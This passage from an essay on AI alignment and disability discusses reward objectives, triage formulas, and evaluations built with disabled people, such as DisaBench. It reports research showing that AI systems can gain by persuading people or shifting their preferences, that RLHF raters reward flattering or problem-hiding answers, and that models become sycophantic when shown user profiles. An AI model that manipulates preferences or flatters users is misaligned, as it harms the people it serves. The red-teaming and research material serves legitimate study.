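A system that plans ten years ahead chooses persuasion over the lift, even if the lift is free. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a fairly broad class of cases, influencing a person scores better over a long enough period if the person gives higher ratings on average after being changed. Planning only for the short term does not prevent this, because some influence, such as their example of clickbait, scores better immediately.

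"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize and finds that each either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

| Ratings that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's ratings at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Her ratings at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before the system changed her |
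| Her ratings at the start | Can hold her to her old preferences |
| Ratings she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her preferences improve, and can still influence her |
| Ratings at each moment, if the AI leaves her preferences on their natural course | Often permits only inaction |
| Her rating of the next step alone | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
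| One set of ratings that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change her |
| All the ratings she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Standard RLHF is closest to the second row, since raters judge an answer after reading it. They can prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides a problem.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would protect the wheelchair user from persuasion, because she now rates a life indoors poorly. It would fail the woman in the institution. If she prefers to stay now but would favour leaving once she had a flat of her own, the rule forbids moving her. Doing nothing would then continue an arrangement that other people imposed on her, even though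 it looks neutral in the model.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make a related criticism of the cautious test, which they expect to recommend inaction often because inaction always passes. They think AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit how it does so. Their system would maximize an estimate of the person's wellbeing within limits. One is that conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values must stay below a threshold. Another is that she must not reject the outcome when she looks back from the end.

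The persuaded wheelchair user could pass both tests, because she would feel no conflict and would endorse the result. Protecting her would then depend entirely on Kanwal and Tran's further aims of preventing manipulation, keeping beliefs accurate and leaving people empowered. Their proposal is an untested sketch, but it usefully separates what the AI does from how designers present the options. A care-planning app with no entry for "lift" could teach people not to ask for one, even if every answer it gave was honest.

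### Other objectives, tried on one case

Suppose an AI system allocates a town's care to maximize total life satisfaction. Rosa and Mina, from the earlier example, use wheelchairs and live in buildings without lifts. Rosa, who has had ten years to adapt, rates her life at 6, and Mina, the newcomer, rates hers at 4. Tom is nondisabled and rates his at 8. The system faces two separate decisions. Rosa and Tom both need the last intensive-care place, and either would live ten more years with it. The town can also afford one lift, which would raise either Rosa's or Mina's rating to 7.

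The system saves Tom, because ten years at 8 outweigh ten at 6, and gives Mina the lift, because her score would rise more. The first decision values Rosa's life below Tom's. The second penalizes her for having coped, though it is easier to defend, since Mina is unhappier now. Here is how the alternatives would decide:

| Objective or rule | Intensive-care place | Lift | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
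| Equal value for saving lives, as a constraint | Equal claims | Mina | Some American laws require it; proposed for AI |
| Total capabilities | Tom | Equal claims | Economists measure capabilities; proposed for AI |
| Quantile welfare | Tom, on a tie-break | Mina, on a tie-break | Calculated from survey data |
| Inequality-averse sum | Tom | Mina, by a wider margin | Calculated from survey data |
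| Separate models for groups | The models may disagree | Depends on disabled raters | Developers have tried the methods |
| Role-based norms | Depends on the norm | Depends on the norm | Partly tried |

**Equal value as a constraint.** A constraint rules out some actions before the system maximizes anything. Kazeev and Phan (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper against training AI on people's aggregated preferences, that no gain in the objective can justify violating a constraint. Their constraints are accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A rule that disability must not lower anyone's priority for rescue would work the same way and would give Rosa and Tom an even chance.

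The constraint leaves the lift with Mina, since a lift doesn't save a life. The constraint also doesn't correct biased predictions, such as the extra SOFA points for a patient who has never spoken. If it lets years of life count, patients' choices between treatments can bring back the cycle in Alice and Beth's case. Gabriel also notes that current methods need designers to specify constraints completely in advance, and that even then a trained system tends to respect them only approximately. For a simple tie like this one, developers could avoid that problem by having ordinary software draw lots.

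**Capabilities.** Neither Rosa nor Mina is able to leave home, so an objective that counts capabilities gives them equal claims to the lift, and Rosa's contentment no longer weakens hers. Gabriel thinks there is fairly wide agreement on the core elements of wellbeing, such as health, shelter, education and social relationships, and that measures of capability have gained some acceptance across cultures.

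But a system that maximized total capabilities would have the same fault as the QALY. It would still save Tom, because he can do more with his ten years. Gabriel accepts that an account of people's interests doesn't settle how to trade one person's claims against another's. Designers would also have to decide what to do if Rosa was offered the lift and said she would rather have something else.

**Quantile welfare.** Suppose the objective is the median satisfaction of the three people, with death at 0. Saving Rosa gives scores of 0, 4 and 6, and saving Tom gives 0, 4 and 8, so the median is 4 either way. The tie-break in Manski's earlier work on individual choice compares further quantiles in turn. It selects Tom once it reaches the top score, which removes the apparent room for a lottery. The lift also produces a tie, with a median of 7, and the same tie-break selects Mina.

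Quantiles can also combine the raters' answers about a single health state, but a low quantile may then harm the people it seems to protect. In Manski and Mullahy's results, state 55333, in which a person is unable to walk about, wash or dress, has the same mean value as state 35143, which includes severe pain but no trouble with usual activities.

| State | 25% quantile | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|
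| 55333 | 0 or below | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 35143 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

A planner who chose the 25% quantile out of concern for the worst off would let the most pessimistic raters set the weight. Extending the life of someone in the first state would then have zero or negative value. One advantage of quantiles is that they require only that people can rank outcomes.

**Inequality-averse sums.** Most people seem to want some priority for those who are worse off. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, 2025) asked 300 people in Britain to choose between policies that would give everyone the same satisfaction and policies with winners and losers. In choices that didn't involve death, 87% were averse to inequality, whatever their politics. Average satisfaction in Britain was 7.45, but by these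 preferences the actual distribution was only as good as everyone having 6.53, or 5.69 using the median participant's preferences. The drop is considerably smaller if people overestimated the tiny probabilities in the questions.

A simple inequality-averse objective adds up the square roots of satisfaction scores instead of the scores. Rosa's ten years then count for 87% as much as Tom's, up from 75%, but a maximizer still saves Tom every time. When allocating the lift, Mina's gain rises from 3 times Rosa's to 3.3 times, so Rosa's contentment puts her at a greater disadvantage. An objective that counted whole lifetimes might favor saving Rosa, if her past had been bad enough.

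The survey also relied on outsiders' guesses. The worst-off of its five imaginary people was physically unable to work, see friends or play sport, was always lonely and often couldn't pay the bills. Participants typically guessed this person's satisfaction at 2 out of 10. The description combines disability with poverty and isolation, so nobody can tell how much of the low rating each caused.

In the example of the newly paralysed man, a reward model trained only on disabled raters would put B ahead by 1.39. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reweights mixed data to train reward models for particular purposes, and a developer could train such a model by using comparisons by disabled people as the target. *Distributional Preference Learning* keeps a single model but has it estimate a spread of scores for each answer, so a wide spread can reveal a hidden disagreement. In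 experiments, it detected such disagreements and made chatbots harder to trick into unsafe answers.

Either method would stop the majority from silently outvoting disabled people, but neither settles the choice between Rosa and Tom. If one group's model treats them equally and the other's favours Tom, someone still has to choose which model to follow. Using a separate model for disabled users also requires finding out who they are, and one model may not suit them all, since a blind lawyer and a man with an intellectual disability may want quite different answers.

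Tailoring can also make a model too agreeable. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. They tested profiles, not separate reward models, but the risk is similar. A chatbot that knew Rosa had accepted life indoors might be too quick to agree that she didn't need a lift.

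Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects, instead of ranking all outcomes by a single number. A triage system might consider only short-term survival, disregard stable impairments and draw lots between patients with similar chances. A system that allocates home adaptations might consider whether people can get out of their front door, but not how happy they are. Under these norms, Rosa has an equal claim in both cases, and neither system has to calculate the value of her life.

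Part of this approach is already in use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers who train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, or to follow written principles, are already teaching them norms for an assistant, though the developers call this learning preferences. For judgments of harm, the researchers suggest choosing raters from the people a harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In the example of the newly paralysed man, that could let the 15% prevail. Fair negotiation over what a triage system should do is still a proposal.

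Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation can endorse bad values if the negotiators hold them. Tennessee's 2020 exclusion of some people with advanced neuromuscular disease was a norm for a specific role, and it was worse for those patients than many formulas would have been. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that a standard must be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and that people with neuromuscular disease had good reason to reject Tennessee's. But a hypothetical right to reject a rule protects patients only if its writers can foresee the objection.

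## DisaBench and other evaluations built with disabled people

Disabled people may notice objections to a rule that its writers would miss, but someone has to ask them in time. In *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Dev and colleagues (2023) ran 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people probed a chatbot and discussed its answers. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), who work at Microsoft, also gave disabled people a say in what counts as harm. For *DisaBench*, they wrote 175 prompts for testing language models and had people with disabilities rate the answers.

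### Agreeing on twelve harms

The project began with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. The team also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. Kim and colleagues don't report whether they paid the participants.

Testers and disabled contributors then settled the categories of harm in five working sessions. They kept a category only if testers could observe it in models' answers and disabled contributors recognised it as harmful. The contributors could therefore veto a category, but they couldn't add one that the testers had failed to observe. Twelve categories survived, in five groups:

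| Group | What it covers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physical danger, lost opportunities, pressure to hide a disability | 49 |
| Representational harms | Dehumanization, stereotypes, erasure, pity or glorification, worse answers for disabled users | 81 |
| Behaviour reinforcement | Feeding harmful patterns linked to neurodivergence or mental illness | 22 |
| Denial of human rights | Shutting people out of rights or services | 11 |
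| Digital strain | Answers too long or disorganized for some people to process | 12 |

Testers and disability experts on the team wrote most of the 175 prompts by hand. GPT-4o drafted 26 by changing the disability in an existing prompt, and a disability expert revised them. Of the full set, 81 are ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. The other 94 are meant to provoke a bad answer, for example by asking for reasons why people with learning disabilities shouldn't be teachers. Some of the tactics came from workshop participants, who had noticed that models were more likely to produce discriminatory reasoning when the user wrote as an employer or policymaker.

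### 525 answers and a fifth rater

The team gave every prompt to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Two raters from a group of four labelled each answer harmful or safe without knowing which model had produced it. The four raters had experience of mobility impairments, neurodivergence, mental illness or low vision.

One answer told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another gave a full list of things that could go wrong outside to a user who felt unsafe leaving home. Ordinary questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Stereotyping was the most common fault, making up 42% of the answers that both raters called harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful answers, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%.

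The two raters disagreed about 143 of the 525 answers. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on 73% of the answers. Because they called about three quarters of answers safe, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 61%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.3. Kappa was only 0.09 for pity, though that figure comes from 33 answers. Agreement was much better on physical danger. The raters used the same instructions throughout, so Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to real disagreement among disabled people about what counts as pity.

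A fifth rater settled the disputes, judging 57 of the answers harmful and 86 safe. The overall harm rate depends heavily on this step:

| Treatment of the 143 disputed answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Count them all as safe | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 17.5% |
| Let the fifth rater decide | 23.6% |
| Count them all as harmful | 40.0% |

The fifth rater, who had the final say on the cases where judgment mattered most, had experience of red teaming but not of disability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own disability matched the prompt. Giving this rater the final say conflicted with the team's reason for recruiting disabled raters, which was that outsiders miss such harms.

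With the fifth rater's decisions included, the harm rate was 32.0% for Llama, 22.9% for Grok and 16.0% for Phi. Microsoft's own model did best and all three authors served as raters, which is awkward. But the raters didn't know which model they were judging, and the order is the same without the disputed answers. Differences between disabilities are harder to interpret. Prompts about vision led to harm in 37.3% of cases and those about neurodiversity and learning in 17.5%, but some groups are small, and the team had no direct experience of deafness. All three models are also well behind current ones, so the method will stay relevant longer than the rates.

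One way to reduce the human labour is to have language models draft the questions and check the answers. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to draft 50 questions about accessibility, and two people kept 35 of them. Language models then checked how many of nine types of disability each answer mentioned. The 17 models tested covered between 44% and 64% of the types on average, and often left out speech impairments. GPT-4.1 scored highest, but it had also drafted the questions and helped to grade the answers. The test can detect omissions, but an answer that mentions blindness gets credit for coverage even if its advice to blind people is unsafe. AccessEval also relied on automatic scores.

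### Whose ratings differ, and by how much

To find out whether it matters who does the rating, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 nondisabled Americans, each of whom rated up to ten comments from 1 to 10. Four language models and three commercial toxicity filters rated the comments too. The average ratings were:

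| Rater | Ableist comments: toxicity | Ableist comments: ableism | Other comments: ableism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Nondisabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Toxicity filters | 3.34 to 4.03 | Not rated | Not rated |

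Disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point higher than nondisabled people did, but the two groups rated the ableism of the other comments almost identically. The gap might be smaller for everyday comments, because the researchers searched for posts in which disabled people called out ableism.

The models scored some comments too low and others too high. One comment called autism a gift because it "makes you smart". Disabled raters gave it 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Another comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude gave it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled raters gave it 1.33. If a developer raised all the scores to correct the first mistake, the second would get worse, and a filter might then remove posts by disabled people who were objecting to abuse.

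Raters' experience also affects what they regard as common sense. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, examined three sets of questions that developers use to test language models. One question is what a light breakfast before work would help someone avoid. The official answer is a full stomach, but indigestion may be a better answer for a person with long COVID, which often upsets digestion. Five of the authors checked 300 questions from each set for assumptions that people don't have autism, long COVID or a vision impairment. For each condition, the five included people with and without it.

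About 15% of the questions contained such an assumption if one flag from an annotator with the relevant condition was enough. But the two annotators with a given condition agreed on flagging no more than 2% of the questions in any set. Shared experience improved agreement on one set, where the autistic annotators had a kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.01 for the others. It didn't help with vision, perhaps because glasses corrected the annotators' impairments in most situations. A blind annotator might have flagged quite different questions.

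Halevy and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two other models to find the same assumptions. The best score was 59%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The scores may be low partly because a single annotator's flag counted as the right answer.

Some evidence also favours the models. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked more than 100 disabled people to compare GPT-4o's comments on ableist stories with comments by disabled annotators. Participants agreed with both equally but preferred the model's, because its style was more consistent and easier to read. This seems to conflict with Phutane and colleagues, whose disabled participants found models' explanations clinical and judgmental and wanted them to include personal experience. But Smith and colleagues had told their annotators to write like a spell checker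 and leave out anecdotes, which removed much of what Phutane's participants wanted. Smith and colleagues also combined comments from several people, so it isn't surprising that a single model sounded more consistent. A developer could reasonably use a model to word an explanation while leaving disabled people to decide what is harmful.

### From objections to weights

Finding faults in a model's answers doesn't tell its designers what it should aim for. For quality weights, Lundberg, in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, offers researchers five questions to ask themselves:

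- What evidence shows that the health condition, and not a physical or social barrier, lowers quality of life?
- How far do I treat the nondisabled body and mind as ideal?
- Does my method equate nondisabled people's imagination with disabled people's experience?
- Could the results depend on how much ableism there is in one place or period?
- Does my method fairly include disabled people of colour and others who face several forms of discrimination?

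The British weights do badly on the third question. Lundberg, who is disabled, adds that including disabled people in a general sample doesn't solve this, because they remain a minority in it.

These questions can help identify a bad weight, but to produce a better one, researchers would have to turn each question into a measurement. For the first question, they might compare wheelchair users in buildings with and without lifts. If the two groups were otherwise alike and rated their lives at 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, the lack of a lift would account for half of the second group's 0.4 shortfall from 1. Someone would still have to decide whether to leave that half out of the weight, as Persad proposes for losses that come from injustice.

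In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) turned discussion into a working formula. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue sends surplus food to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. It wanted an algorithm to share the food more fairly, because 20% of the organizations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organizations, and paid them $10 an hour.

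Interviews had already identified the factors that people thought mattered, such as travel time and local poverty. Each participant then chose between two invented recipients 40 to 50 times, and software inferred that person's weights from the choices:

score of a recipient = (weight of travel time × travel time) + (weight of poverty × poverty rate) + …

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Those who finished the process picked whichever of their two models represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the leading options and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than staff had, without making delivery less efficient.

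WeBuildAI keeps each person's weights separate until the vote, unlike a reward model trained on pooled preferences, so staff can see, for example, that volunteers would have chosen differently. But the method has a serious gap, because the people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organizations could represent their interests. The equivalent in disability services would be letting an institution's managers speak for its residents.

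### Outvoted at the last step

A majority vote can undo much of this work. Suppose a hospital used WeBuildAI's method to decide whether Rosa, who uses a wheelchair, or Tom gets the last intensive-care bed. Among 100 residents, 85 are nondisabled and rank saving Tom first, a lottery second and saving Rosa last. The 15 disabled residents rank the lottery first, saving Rosa second and saving Tom last. An option earns 2 points for each first-place ranking and 1 for each second-place ranking.

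| Division of 100 votes | Tom | Lottery | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per resident | 170 | 115 | 15 |
| 50 votes for each group | 100 | 150 | 50 |

If everyone has one vote, Tom wins, even though the software has modelled every disabled resident's views accurately. The lottery wins only if disabled people hold more than a third of the votes, so the result depends largely on how the votes are divided. In Pittsburgh, participants chose the division themselves, on average giving the charity's staff 46% of the votes and recipient organizations 24%.

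*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems built from parts that different people contribute. The researchers ran their own systems centrally and haven't tried such a vote. They also mention weighting votes by contribution, which would leave disabled people with little influence if they contributed few parts.

In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee first agrees on the kinds of impact that public projects should have, and these become parameters in the algorithm that divides the budget. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their part of a virtual budget. The algorithm extends the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can cover the cost together. If 100 residents share £100,000, the 15 disabled residents control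 £15,000. They can pay for a £12,000 ramp even if the other 85 don't want it, provided they haven't spent their money on other projects. They couldn't pay for a £20,000 lift without more supporters. The method also has no obvious use when two patients need one hospital bed, which is harder to share fairly than a budget.

A veto may work better than a vote on questions of equal treatment, as it did for the harm categories in DisaBench. But disabled people disagree with one another, so someone has to decide who can use the veto. If any one person could veto a rule, a hospital might end up with no rule. If a veto required all disabled members to agree, one of them could block an objection shared by all the others.

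Participants are also unlikely to be typical. An employee network, for example, reaches only people with jobs, and Smith and colleagues required their annotators to have a degree and some training in disability or diversity. Small adjustments can widen access. Smith and colleagues paid bonuses to annotators who needed longer, often because they used assistive technology, and Phutane and colleagues allowed an hour for a 15-minute survey. But extra time won't help someone with a profound intellectual disability to use a rating scale. Designers would instead need evidence from that person's behaviour, and help from people who know her well and don't run the service.

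Even a representative group can take part without changing anything. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may wear people out, and DisaBench does not oblige a company to fix or withhold a model that fails. The organizers' choice of questions can also limit what participation achieves. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the case of algorithms that assign students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back progress towards justice. Similarly, residents who can vote only on whether Rosa or Mina gets the town's one lift have no way to demand that landlords install lifts in every building.

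### A language model as disability advocate

Simulating panel members might avoid the problems of recruitment and fatigue. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had OpenAI's o3 model play all six members of a panel that had to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. One was a disability-rights advocate, and the others in the first debate were a nurse, a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a Catholic bioethicist. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted on four fixed rules.

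The advocate argued well. It raised the familiar objections to SOFA scores and to taking ventilators from patients who recover slowly, and it proposed recalibrated scores and a lottery as the main method of allocation. That proposal wasn't on the ballot, so the advocate voted for the rule it considered least damaging.

That rule won by four votes to two. It ranks patients by predicted survival, holds a lottery only if patients tie for the last ventilator, and doesn't let doctors take a ventilator from one patient to give to another. In the lottery, people from deprived areas and health service staff get an extra ticket. The rule would protect a disabled patient who recovers slowly. But the woman with cerebral palsy and 2 extra SOFA points would still rank below the man with the same chance of survival, so she would never reach the lottery.

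In a second debate, a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist. The same rule won four to two, although three of the four remaining characters changed their votes. Zohny takes this as evidence that a panel's membership affects its conclusions. That is plausible, but he ran each panel only once, and a model's answers vary between runs, so some of the change could be chance. He also found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately, and warns that someone would need to check the advocate's claim that researchers had validated SOFA only on nondisabled patients.

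A hospital could still use a simulated advocate as a cheap first check on a draft protocol, especially before officials publish it, but this is a poor substitute for asking disabled people. By 2025, o3 could probably draw on objections that disability organizations had published in 2020, and a model has less relevant material to draw on when a harm is new. The simulated advocate could also only vote, whereas the Alabama groups could file a federal complaint.

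Zohny presents the system as a tool for exploring arguments and suggests adding human experts and patient advocates to future panels. Researchers could then give a new triage protocol separately to disabled people and to the simulated advocate, and count the objections that only the disabled people raised.
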